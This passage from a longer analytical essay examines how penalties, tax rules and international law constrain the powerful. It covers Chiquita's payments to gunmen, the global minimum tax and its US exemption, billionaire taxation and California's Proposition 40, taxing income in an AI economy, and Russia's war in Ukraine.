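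Delay reduced the effective penalties further. If the company's money earned 8% a year, it could have covered both the 2007 fine and the 2024 award by setting aside about $22 million in 2001, less than half of those profits. This figure leaves out legal fees, which must have been large, and assumes that the managers knew in 2001 that they would get caught. If they thought the chance was one in three, the expected penalty was about $7 million.

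The remaining claims could change this. The jury's award was about $4.8 million for each death, and EarthRights International's *Caso Chiquita Brands* counts thousands of claims against the company. At that rate, compensation for 270 deaths would be about $1.3 billion, roughly what Chiquita's present owners agreed to pay for the company in 2014, including its debts. So the penalty could in principle have been large enough to deter the company. But the executives who approved the payments had good reason to expect that any penalty would come late and that shareholders would pay it. That makes the prison sentences in Colombia more important, because a company cannot serve them for its managers.

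### When the rich prefer law

Wealth alone doesn't determine whether a person chooses law or force. Someone still fighting for a smelter can gain a great deal from a murder, but once he owns the smelter, he gains from a rule against seizing one by force. Vladimir Potanin, one of the winners of Russia's privatisation, said in 2003 that even the victors in the "corporate wars" had lost more than they gained. By then he had a great deal to lose. Owners like him wanted courts to protect their property without investigating how they had acquired it.

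Businesses can more easily choose law over violence when their accounts are clean, their rivals obey the law, and the other side cannot bribe or intimidate the court. Wealthy Russians took their largest disputes to London partly because courts there met this last condition. The same company can also choose differently in different places, as Chiquita did when it paid gunmen in Urabá while running an ordinary legal department in Ohio.

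Most of these reasons for preferring law apply only when the opponent can retaliate. Russian firms gave up force against one another partly because each could expect gunmen in return. A banana worker's widow could not send gunmen to Chiquita, and for years she had no practical way to sue it either. When the victims are people in her position, whoever paid for the violence faces consequences only if a court can hold them liable, and in this case the first trial came 20 years after the payments ended.

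## The global minimum tax and the taxation of the very rich

Yukos cut its tax bill by trading through companies in low-tax regions of Russia. Multinational companies do much the same across borders, usually legally, because each government sets its own tax rates and many want to attract business. *Tax competition* is rivalry between governments that lower taxes to attract companies, profits or rich residents. It becomes destructive competition when they all end up with less revenue.

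Suppose companies in each of two countries earn 100 and both governments tax profits at 30%, so each collects 30. One government cuts its rate to 20%, and companies move 60 of their profits there from the other country. The government that cut its rate now collects 32, and its neighbour collects 12. The neighbour does better by matching the cut, and once the profits return, each government collects 20. If either government then went back to 30% alone, it would collect only 12, but if it cut its rate again, to 13%, it would collect slightly more than 20.

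The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, found that the average official corporate tax rate across more than 100 countries fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s. Revenue held up better than rates, partly because profits grew. Much of the profit that moved to low-tax countries moved only on paper. For example, a drug company can transfer its patents to an Irish subsidiary and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties there, without moving a laboratory. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

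### A floor of 15%

In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed that companies with revenue above €750 million a year should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company pays less than that in one country, several governments get a chance to collect the difference. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) describes the order in which they can do so.

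Suppose a German group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, leaving it 10 short of the 15% minimum. That country can collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Germany can collect it as the parent company's home country. If Germany does not either, other countries where the group operates can collect it, divided according to how many of the group's workers and how much of its equipment each country has.

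Under the minimum tax, a company pays 15% whichever government collects it. A country that keeps its rate at 5% therefore attracts no companies by doing so and lets another government collect the remaining 10 percentage points, so it is better off collecting them itself. This makes the minimum tax nearly self-enforcing in Weingast's sense, provided that enough countries adopt the rules. But the rules exempt a modest return on payroll and physical assets, so governments can still use low taxes to compete for factories.

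The first countries applied the tax in 2024. By January 2026 more than 55 jurisdictions had adopted at least part of it, according to Bruegel, and 46 had a domestic top-up tax, including most low-tax and no-tax ones. Saudi Arabia will introduce one in January 2027 (Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia to impose 15% minimum top-up tax on multinational companies* (2026)). Ireland, which had attracted American companies with a 12.5% rate, expects the top-up to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer run, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion of corporate tax in November 2026, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributes to both the top-up and strong earnings at technology companies.

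### How the United States won an exemption

On 20 January 2025, Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. His administration objected most to the rule that applies last, which would let France tax the French subsidiary of an American group because the group had paid too little tax in Bermuda. The objection has some merit, since France would be taxing profit earned elsewhere. But without that rule, a government could protect its own companies from the minimum by not collecting it.

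Congress then drafted section 899, which would have heavily taxed the American income of investors from countries that used the rule. In June 2025 the G7 group of large rich democracies agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the measure (Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026)). All 147 members of the wider negotiating group accepted the exemption in January 2026. The exemption covers financial years from the start of 2026, but American multinationals must still pay domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them (EY 2026).

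The United States has its own minimum tax of 14% on its companies' foreign profits. The tax is based on a company's average rate across all foreign countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. Suppose a company earns $100 in a country with no tax and $100 in a country that taxes profits at 28%. Its average rate is 14%, so it owes no further US tax. Under the global rules, it would owe $15 on its untaxed profit. It now avoids that charge unless the zero-tax country has its own top-up tax.

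The Bruegel analysis argues that European countries had large enough markets to tax American groups but gave in because they feared retaliation. The campaign group Tax Justice Network went further in *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms*, calling the deal a surrender of tax rights to Trump. Yet the minimum tax survived losing its most powerful supporter, mainly because low-tax countries had their own good reasons to keep collecting it.

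The same deal may also revive some tax competition, because it lets governments give certain tax breaks, tied to payroll and physical assets, without triggering a top-up. According to Bruegel's *How global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives*, nobody published an assessment of what this would cost before the members agreed to it. In September 2026 the members published a method for reviewing one another's laws, but the reviews have not started (Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026)).

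### How much it raises

The OECD has repeatedly lowered its estimate.

| Estimate | Extra revenue, as a share of the world's corporate tax |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast made in 2023 | About 9% |
| Forecast made in 2024 | 6.5–8.1% |
| Forecast made in July 2026, with the American exemption | 3.2–5.4% a year |
| Estimate for 2024, the first year | 2.4–3.4% |

The 2026 forecast comes from OECD (2026), and the other figures come from *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel 2026). Adam Michel works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and thinks the tax costs too much for what it raises. He says the early forecasts relied on old data and assumed that nearly every country would join. The exemption cannot have caused the weak first year, because it started only in 2026.

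The OECD found no significant fall in investment or employment at the affected companies in 2024. Michel reasonably replies that one year is too short to tell. He is less persuasive when he says that countries could have achieved the same result if each had taxed its own multinationals. A country that did so alone would give its companies a reason to move their headquarters, and the agreement was meant to remove that reason.

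Even so, the extra revenue is small. Corporate tax provides about 12% of tax revenue in the average OECD country, so a 5.4% rise in corporate tax revenue would add less than 1% to the total. The minimum tax may matter more for reducing tax competition between countries. The OECD expects companies to shift 23–45% less profit, and the gaps between countries' effective tax rates to shrink by about a fifth to a quarter.

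### What the richest people pay

A minimum tax on companies reaches rich people only indirectly, through the companies they own. The total tax they pay is hard to measure because tax returns record income, not wealth. For *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (2025), Akcan Balkir, Emmanuel Saez, Danny Yagan and Gabriel Zucman matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to their personal, business, estate and gift tax returns for 2010–2020. They counted as income each person's share of the profits of companies that person owned, whether or not the companies paid it out, and included the same share of the companies' taxes in the tax that person paid.

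On this measure, the richest 400 or so paid 24% of their income in tax in 2018–2020, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for the highest-paid workers. The rate for the richest had been 30% in 2010–2017, before Trump's first tax law lowered the corporate rate. Their rate was low partly because their large companies kept most of their profits instead of paying dividends, so little of that profit was subject to personal income tax. Many of their other businesses reported losses for tax purposes while showing profits in their accounts.

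France has a similar pattern. In *Do Billionaires Pay Taxes?* (2023), Laurent Bach and colleagues linked French households' tax records to those of their companies. Their effective tax rate rose to 46% for the top 0.1% of households, then fell to 26% for the 75 or so at the very top.

The result depends heavily on what counts as income. Suppose a founder's share of her company's profit is $3 billion, on which the company pays $0.5 billion in tax. The company pays her $0.3 billion in dividends, on which she pays $0.1 billion in tax, and her shares rise in value by $10 billion.

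| What counts as her income | Income ($ billion) | Tax counted ($ billion) | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividends | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Her share of the company's profit | 3.0 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Dividends and the rise in her shares | 10.3 | 0.1 | 1% |

Balkir and his co-authors used the second definition. A 2021 White House study used something close to the third and found that the 400 wealthiest families paid 8.2% of their income in federal income tax. Supporters of the first definition point out that a rise in share prices can vanish before the owner sells. But an owner can borrow against her shares in the meantime, and under American law the gain escapes income tax if she dies without selling. The second definition avoids most of this dispute because profits are much steadier than share prices. It treats the corporate tax as falling on owners. If workers bear part of it through lower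 wages, the richest pay less than 24%.

David Splinter, an economist on the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, has criticised earlier estimates by Saez and Zucman for leaving out tax credits that the government pays to poor families, which made the poor seem to pay more tax than they do. His criticism affects comparisons between billionaires and the poor more than estimates of billionaires' own tax rate.

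### Whether they leave

Most rich people do not move away when their taxes rise, although governments often say this risk prevents them from taxing the rich more. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young et al., 2016) tracked every American with an income above $1 million over 13 years and found that about 2.4% of them moved to another state in a year, compared with 2.9% of everyone. People with high incomes tend to have businesses, clients and families where they live. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen et al., 2024) estimates from wealth taxes in Sweden and Denmark that one extra percentage point of tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run.

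But people can reduce their taxes without moving. California raised its top income tax rates in 2012, and Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu (2024) found that changes in behaviour cost the state about 45% of the expected extra revenue in the first year. Most of the loss came from people who stayed and reported less income.

Billionaires also seem more mobile than ordinary millionaires. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found in *Taxing Billionaires* (2023) that many on the *Forbes* list left states that taxed large estates. Most states would still gain from an estate tax, because it would raise more than they would lose in income tax from billionaires who left. California was an exception because it taxes high incomes so heavily that each departure costs the state a lot of revenue.

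### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. A healthcare workers' union proposed it to replace federal money that Congress had cut, and expected it to raise $100 billion. The tax would have applied to billionaires living in the state on 1 January 2026, so one with $10 billion could save up to $500 million by leaving before then.

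Some billionaires left, including the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page. A Stanford study reported by CBS News estimated that departures had removed $540 billion, or 30%, of the state's billionaire wealth, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion. Departures alone would reduce the $100 billion estimate to about $70 billion, so more than half of the gap between the two estimates must come from other assumptions. Economists disagreed about the tax itself, with Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supporting it. A national tax would have been harder to escape by moving, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

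California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count on 9 November. Wealthy opponents had given $378.4 million to defeat it, including $102 million from Sergey Brin, while supporters raised $33.5 million (Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which the same donors had backed. It bans future state taxes on financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it (WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*).

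Opponents' spending probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much. Public opinion turned against the California tax while opponents advertised heavily across the state, according to Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*. But Governor Gavin Newsom, the largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood also opposed it. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies ballot measures, told Jefferson Public Radio that money rarely changes people's core values but can be used to exploit their uncertainty. The same day, in campaigns with far less spending, Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million and Coloradans raised rates on high incomes. Californians also extended a tax increase on high incomes.

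The campaign was cheap for the donors. Even if the tax would have raised only $30 billion, spending $378 million was worthwhile if it increased the chance of defeat by about 1.3 percentage points. Olson's problem of collective action hardly affects billionaires, because each has enough at stake to pay for a large part of a campaign alone, which a patient who might lose health insurance cannot do. AI companies have also spent heavily on elections, though mainly over regulation.

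Lobbying over details can pay even better than a public campaign. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that the companies that lobbied for this saved about $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure is higher than the return on an extra dollar of lobbying, since Congress might have passed the law with less of it. Still, the lobbying would have paid off even if it had produced only 1% of the savings.

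### When less income comes from work

Most workers cannot move their pay to a tax haven, which is one reason governments tax it so heavily. Personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on pay, provide about half of tax revenue in OECD countries. Suppose a country taxes income from work at 40% and income from capital at 15%. If AI shifted much of the country's income from workers to owners without changing the total, tax revenue would fall.

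| | Before | After | After, with a higher rate on capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour income, taxed at 40% | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Tax rate on capital | 15% | 15% | 27.5% |
| Revenue | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The country is as rich as before, but its government has lost a third of its revenue. To recover it, the government has to raise the tax rate on capital income from 15% to 27.5%. Growth could also replace the lost revenue, but if labour income stayed at 20, total income would have to rise by about two thirds.

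The higher rate would raise more revenue than the old one unless about 45% of the capital income left the country. None of the migration studies suggests that people would leave on that scale, but companies can move profits more easily than people can move. The global minimum tax would help only a little, because another country could still charge 15% and undercut this one by 12.5 points.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what governments could tax instead in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025). They distinguish two stages. In the first, AI has replaced much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, reproduce their formula for the most that taxes on labour could raise as a share of national income:

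maximum = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how far people reduce their taxable work when rates rise. If ε is 0.5, the most that a tax on labour can raise falls from about 46% of national income when the labour share is 60% to about 18% when it is 20%. No government taxes labour close to this ceiling, but the ceiling approaches zero as the labour share does.

For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption. These are collected where people live and shop, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its profits, and they discourage investment less than a tax on capital does. Governments could also tax luxuries at a higher rate. Economists have usually preferred to tax high pay directly, but that argument weakens once pay no longer separates the rich from everyone else. However, a billionaire who spends little of his fortune pays little consumption tax, and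 he can still use the rest for political influence.

In the second stage, AI systems would produce most output and use up much of it, for instance as chips and electricity for more AI. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to fund a government. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less to cut later. The right tax rate depends on how much people value the future relative to the present, which economists cannot decide for them.

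Several proposals would tax AI more directly. AI companies bill customers by the *token*, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on the bill. The revenue would go to the country where the customer uses the AI. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token count. Governments would have more trouble taxing users who run models on their own computers.

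Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing tokens, computing power or robots as inputs to production would make firms produce less efficiently. Irwin and colleagues accept this and would exempt sales to businesses from a token tax. But a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no token tax on the AI, so the tax would do little to preserve those jobs or replace the income tax the accountants had paid.

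*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) predicts that the owners of computing hardware and robots will receive a growing share of all income once AI can do every essential task. It therefore argues that only policies aimed at the ownership of such capital, or the income from it, can reduce inequality for long. Taxes on capital could fund an income for everyone to replace lost wages, but people who no longer pay for the government might lose some of their say in it, a danger seen in oil states.

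They also point out that for people in a country that imports its AI, profits that go to foreign owners are as much out of reach as profits kept by the machines. A government could try to tax those profits before they leave. But many of the leading AI companies are American, and in 2025 other governments gave up part of a tax they had already agreed on because Washington threatened to retaliate.

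## Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the ban on war

The global minimum tax survived the American exemption because other countries could still collect the money themselves. The ban on war is harder to uphold without the strongest states, because stopping an invasion usually takes military force. Russia broke the ban on 24 February 2022 with a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war was still going on in December 2026. Eckel (2026), in *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*, cites Western estimates of more than 500,000 Russian soldiers killed and about twice as many wounded. Ukraine has lost fewer people but a larger share of its population.

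### What the Charter forbids

The United Nations (UN) Charter of 1945 forbids its members to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. The two main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force authorised by the Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

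If the Council finds that a state has broken the peace, it can call on other members to cut off trade, transport and communications with that state. If that would not be enough, it can use air, sea or land forces. All members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. But the Council has no army of its own. Under the Charter, governments were supposed to sign agreements placing troops at its disposal, and none ever did, so the Council depends on governments to volunteer troops.

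The UN Security Council can act only if nine members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member that invades its neighbour can therefore veto any Council enforcement against itself.

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the second day of the invasion that would have required it to stop fighting and withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. Russia also held the Council's presidency, and Ukraine's ambassador objected that it could not preside over a matter that directly concerned it.

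Norway argued that Russia should have abstained because it was a party to the dispute. PBS's *United Nations Security Council holds meeting as Russian invasion of Ukraine continues* reported that the sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII to win more support. Norway's argument was reasonable because, without that reference, the draft looked more like one on which a party must abstain. Russia voted anyway, and nobody could stop it. Even if the draft had passed, it would have provided no means of forcing Russian troops to leave.

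Without the veto, which Ireland called "an anachronism", a majority could vote to use force against a state with nuclear weapons. The members would then have to risk a far larger war or show that they did not mean what they had voted for. But the veto also prevents the Council from enforcing the ban against the five states most able to break it.

The veto also gave Russia some control over what the Council said later. In February 2025 the Council adopted an American text that called for an end to the war. Russia's representative described it as "a common-sense initiative". Members proposed five amendments, including some from European states. According to the United Nations, all five failed, either for lack of votes or because Russia vetoed them.

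Russia has claimed that it acted in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Western governments rejected, according to Gulf Times' *Russia must immediately withdraw from Ukraine*. Britain's ambassador called the claim "absurd". Russia only had to prevent the Security Council from acting on the opposite view, whereas a person who pleads self-defence in a criminal court has to persuade a judge or jury.

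### How other governments voted

Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on war are not legally binding. In March 2022, 141 countries voted to demand that Russia withdraw and only five voted against, according to WSVN's *UN assembly votes to demand that Russia stop war in Ukraine*. Later votes were closer. The United Nations published the count for February 2025, and its *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026) gives the count for February 2026. LB.ua's *Більшість держав-членів ООН не підтримали проєкт резолюції щодо ситуації з правами людини* (2026) gives the latest count, from a vote in an Assembly committee.

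| Date | Subject of the text | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Immediate Russian withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| February 2025 | A just and lasting peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| February 2026 | Immediate ceasefire, return of prisoners and deported people | 107 | 12 | 51 |
| November 2026 (committee) | Human rights in occupied territory | 77 | 17 | 73 |

The texts contained different demands, so the table makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. Some governments also abstained for reasons largely unrelated to approval of the invasion. The Gulf states said they abstained in February 2026 because they were helping with negotiations, which had led to the exchange of more than 4,000 prisoners of war.

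The change in the American vote is harder to dismiss. The United States supported a similar resolution in February 2023, voted against Ukraine's text in 2025 and abstained in 2026, saying that parts of the text could distract from the peace talks it was mediating. In October 2026, 46 countries and the European Union declared that no territory taken by force could be lawfully acquired. Only five of the 46 were outside Europe, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to Deschide.MD's *Nici SUA, nici China pe lista semnatarilor*.

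The votes have denied Russia wide recognition of its conquests, but they have not made it withdraw. The vote of March 2022 was about as clear a signal as governments could give one another, but Russia could keep fighting without the consent of 141 countries as long as it had soldiers, weapons and enough countries willing to trade with it. The ruler in Weingast's model, by contrast, needs the support of some of his citizens.

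### Sanctions, weapons and warrants

With the Council blocked, governments acted separately. On the day of the veto, the American ambassador told the Council that many states were imposing financial sanctions and restricting technology exports to Russia. The United States had also sanctioned Putin and his foreign minister. Western governments froze Russian state assets held abroad, which denied Russia access to the money without military force.

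These measures have not ended the war, and their cost to Russia is hard to separate from the cost of the war. Antena 3's *Recrutările în armata lui Putin scad cu 11%* reports that Russia's regions ran a record combined deficit of 1.5 trillion roubles in 2025, and that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, estimates it could reach 2 trillion in 2026. Dozens of regions have had to cut social spending. Sanctions may have contributed to the deficit, but the regions have also been paying large sums to recruit soldiers.

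Foreign weapons probably restrained Russia more directly, because they helped Ukrainians hold ground that Russia was trying to take. After nearly five years, Russia still did not control all of the four regions it claims. The weapons helped only because Ukrainians were willing to use them. Like the officers in Seoul, Ukrainians made a written rule an obstacle in practice, though they suffered far more for it.

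The International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The court has no police, so it relies on governments to detain him, much as an American judge relies on marshals who work for the president. The ICC can prosecute war crimes committed in Ukraine, but it cannot try Russian leaders for the decision to invade. Ukraine and its European supporters have therefore backed a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression. Neither court can do much to a suspect who stays in Russia while his government remains in power.

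The threat of a trial may deter a leader from starting a war, but once he has started one, it gives him another reason to hold on to power. Soldiers who have fired into a crowd are in a similar position. An amnesty might make peace easier to reach, but it would also give future invaders grounds to expect one.

### Why a cheaper deal was not enough

Most wars end in some kind of settlement, which raises the question of why the two sides did not agree to it before fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a simple example in which two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

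The same holds more generally. Suppose the first state would win with probability p, and that war would cost the two states a and b, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Leaving aside any taste for gambling, both prefer peace if the first state receives a share x, where

p − a < x < p + b.

This range exists as long as war causes losses. A strong state can expect a larger share, but its strength does not explain why it fights for that share when it could negotiate. The absence of a world government does not explain it either, since two states can agree to a deal that avoids those losses without one.

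One explanation is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If both are certain they will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. In 1904 Japan knew much more about its own army and Russia's weaknesses than the Russians did. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining its plans might have stopped them from working.

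The other main explanation is a commitment problem. In an invented example, two countries share a territory that produces $100 a year for ten years. War would cost each country a one-time $100. The weaker country has an even chance of winning now but expects only a 10% chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect $400, which is half of the $1,000 total minus the $100 cost of war. Both countries would prefer a peaceful deal that gave it $450 over the ten years. But after the first year its rival could stop paying, because the weaker country's threat of war would no longer be believable. Even if the rival offered all of the first year's $100, the weaker country would do better to fight.

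Fearon also considered disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne. He doubted that such disputes explain many wars, because governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006) argued that these disputes are commitment problems too.

A large advantage to striking first can also leave no peaceful split that both states would accept. Suppose that in the $100 example, whichever state attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55, so each state needs at least $55 to leave the other alone, and together they need more than the $100 available. Fearon thought that an advantage this large was rare, and that smaller ones mostly make other causes of war more dangerous.

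Both main explanations fit parts of the war in Ukraine. Russia had called its build-up on the border an exercise and repeatedly denied that it would invade. It also seems to have expected an easy victory. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the Nordic countries, told the Assembly in 2026 that the Kremlin had planned on a three-day war. If so, Ukraine may have been stronger than outsiders could see, or Putin's subordinates may have told him what they thought he wanted to hear. The second would be an ordinary failure of judgement, which Fearon's theory doesn't cover because it assumes that leaders make good use of what they know.

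By 2026 the two armies had learned a great deal about each other, so hidden strength no longer explains much, but the commitment problem remains. Dixon (2026), in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*, writes that Russia still demands four entire regions, including land it has not captured. It also wants Ukraine to give up joining NATO, the American-led military alliance, and to demilitarise. If Ukraine agreed, it would have to rely on Russia's promise not to attack again, and it would have fewer means to resist if Russia broke that promise. Russia has objected that a hasty truce would only pause the fighting.

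Ukraine's supporters want security guarantees because the UN Security Council could not enforce the ban on war. The guarantors are meant to take on that role, but guarantees work only if Russia believes that the guarantors would fight.

American envoys resumed talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. Russia and Ukraine agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each, but the US envoy Jared Kushner admitted that talks on territory were deadlocked. Главред's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Trump administration has told European and Ukrainian officials it expects a deal by early January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. Trump denies setting a deadline. Kyrylo Budanov, the Ukrainian president's chief of staff, said that peace by the new year would be a miracle.

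On 25 November Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was still no date for the next round of talks (Report, *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas*, 2026). A week later the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, cast doubt on whether Russia was serious but said the talks would continue (Hyatt, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*, 2026).

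Dixon thinks that Putin cannot risk a real settlement because his government has come to depend on the war. Fearon set aside this kind of explanation, in which a leader may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought it mattered a great deal in practice. A ruler in that position will refuse deals that would be good for his country. How long he can do so depends on whether he can keep finding soldiers.

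### Finding the soldiers

In September 2022 Putin ordered a mobilisation that drew about 300,000 men into the army. Many others left the country to avoid it. He has not ordered a second mobilisation, and Eckel writes that the authorities want above all to avoid frightening the population. Instead, they have paid volunteers to enlist and recruited prisoners and foreign troops.

A new recruit receives at least 400,000 roubles, and most regions add a bonus. The average regional bonus had reached 2.4 million roubles, about €27,000, by late 2026. That was 20% more than a year earlier and 60% more than at the start of 2025, according to the economist Janis Kluge, whose figures Antena 3 reports. Kluge estimates from regional spending on bonuses that 297,000 people signed contracts in the first ten months of 2026, 11% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

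Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's security council, claimed about 200,000 contracts for the first half of 2026, according to Obozrevatel's *Добровольці закінчились, гроші теж* (2026), compared with the roughly 154,000 that Kluge's figures imply. But Medvedev also reported a fall from more than 210,000 a year earlier, so both sources suggest that Russia is recruiting fewer soldiers and paying more for each.

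Russia's defence ministry wanted 409,000 recruits in 2026. To reach that number, it would have had to sign up 112,000 in November and December, after only 34,000 in October. Western intelligence services estimate that about 50,000 Russian soldiers are killed or wounded each month. Some of the wounded return, so the army shrinks by less than the gap between losses and recruitment. Still, analysts at the Institute for the Study of War think recruitment has not made up for losses for several months.

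Specialists disagree about how serious this is. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Eckel's colleagues that Russia was not as short of men as it had been in the summer of 2022. Michael Kofman, also at Carnegie, warned that without more recruits or a mobilisation, Russian forces would start to wear out and could lose ground. Both may be right, because Massicot's view may hold in the short term and Kofman's later on.

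Some regions have cut their bonuses even as recruits have become scarcer. The Insider's *Russian regions are cutting back on bonus payments for contract soldiers* (2026) reports that more than ten had done so since autumn 2025. Mordovia set its payment at 3 million roubles on 18 August 2026 and had reduced it by 15 September. Moscow sets recruitment targets, but the regions pay much of the cost and many have run out of money. A bill submitted in Bashkortostan in November 2026 would cut the budget for bonuses by 1 billion roubles, which the republic's finance ministry explained by saying that fewer people were signing up. The republic pays 1 million roubles per contract, so the cut equals the bonuses for about 1,000 soldiers.

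At least ten regions have also reduced what they pay to the families of soldiers killed in the war. In Bashkortostan, the regional payment fell from 2 million roubles to 100,000 between September 2025 and April 2026, according to Boserup in *Russia's Regions Are Cutting the Price of a Soldier*, a personal newsletter. The federal payment of 5 million roubles has not changed. This is a commitment problem, because a soldier who accepted the promise cannot enforce it after his death. Other men can see what happened to his family, so a government that breaks such promises will probably have to offer new recruits more money up front.

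Officials have also used force to recruit soldiers. In September 2026, on the second day of Russia's parliamentary election, several men in civilian clothes seized Aleksandr Glebov, a 63-year-old pastry chef, while he was walking by the river in Penza. A relative told reporters that they drove him to a recruiting station, where officials pressured him into signing a contract. His family next heard from him at dawn, when he was 600 kilometres away in a truck heading towards the front. Russians call this practice "busification", after the vans that recruiters use.

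Locals in Penza were furious, but a man whom recruiters take alone has little chance to act with others. A mobilisation decree gives hundreds of thousands of families a common reason to protest on the same day, while bonuses, debts and vans bring men into the army one at a time. Recruiting this way lets Putin keep his army going with less risk of collective refusal. Apart from Prigozhin's forces, which mutinied briefly in 2023, no large Russian unit is known to have turned against the government.

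Men who decline to sign military contracts still restrain Putin to some extent, because they make the war more expensive and limit how many troops he can send without another mobilisation. They did not prevent the invasion, because he already had an army in 2022, and they have not forced him to end it. This restraint is weakest among people in debt or in poor regions, who can least afford to turn the money down.

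### What drones have changed

In one week of February 2026, Russia launched about 1,300 attack drones, more than 1,200 guided bombs and 50 missiles at Ukraine, according to Ukraine's deputy foreign minister. Russia can use these weapons to destroy power stations and homes far from the front without asking many soldiers to risk their lives, so soldiers' refusal to fight restrains these attacks much less than it restrains an infantry assault.

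Drones have not removed the need for infantry on either side. Russia still recruits about 1,000 men a day, and Ukraine is suffering heavier losses than Russia in proportion to its population. But drones may have changed which recruits are worth most. When St Petersburg cut its signing bonus from 3.5 million roubles to 1 million in October 2026, the city's website at first let men who joined the drone forces keep the full amount. By November the general bonus had fallen to 400,000 roubles, and recruiters were no longer sure the exception applied, Boserup writes.

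A drone operator can still refuse, and an army still needs other people to build, repair and supply the machines. But the operator may never see the people he kills, and his commander can replace a lost drone without finding another volunteer. Nothing in this war shows that any army can yet take and hold territory with machines alone, but a government that could would no longer face the recruiting problem Russia has now.

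### How unusual the invasion is

The political scientists Mark Zacher and Tanisha Fazal describe a decline in conquest since the Second World War, but Dan Altman found that states kept seizing small pieces of territory. If both findings are right, the ban has worked better against taking over whole countries than against smaller seizures, and Russia's invasion is unusual mainly for its size.

The law may not fully explain that decline. Fearon notes that princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and that nationalism later made this much harder. People who see themselves as a nation are more likely to fight an occupier, or to work badly for one and avoid its taxes. That makes conquest less valuable whether or not a treaty forbids it. This effect depends on the occupier needing something from the people it conquers.

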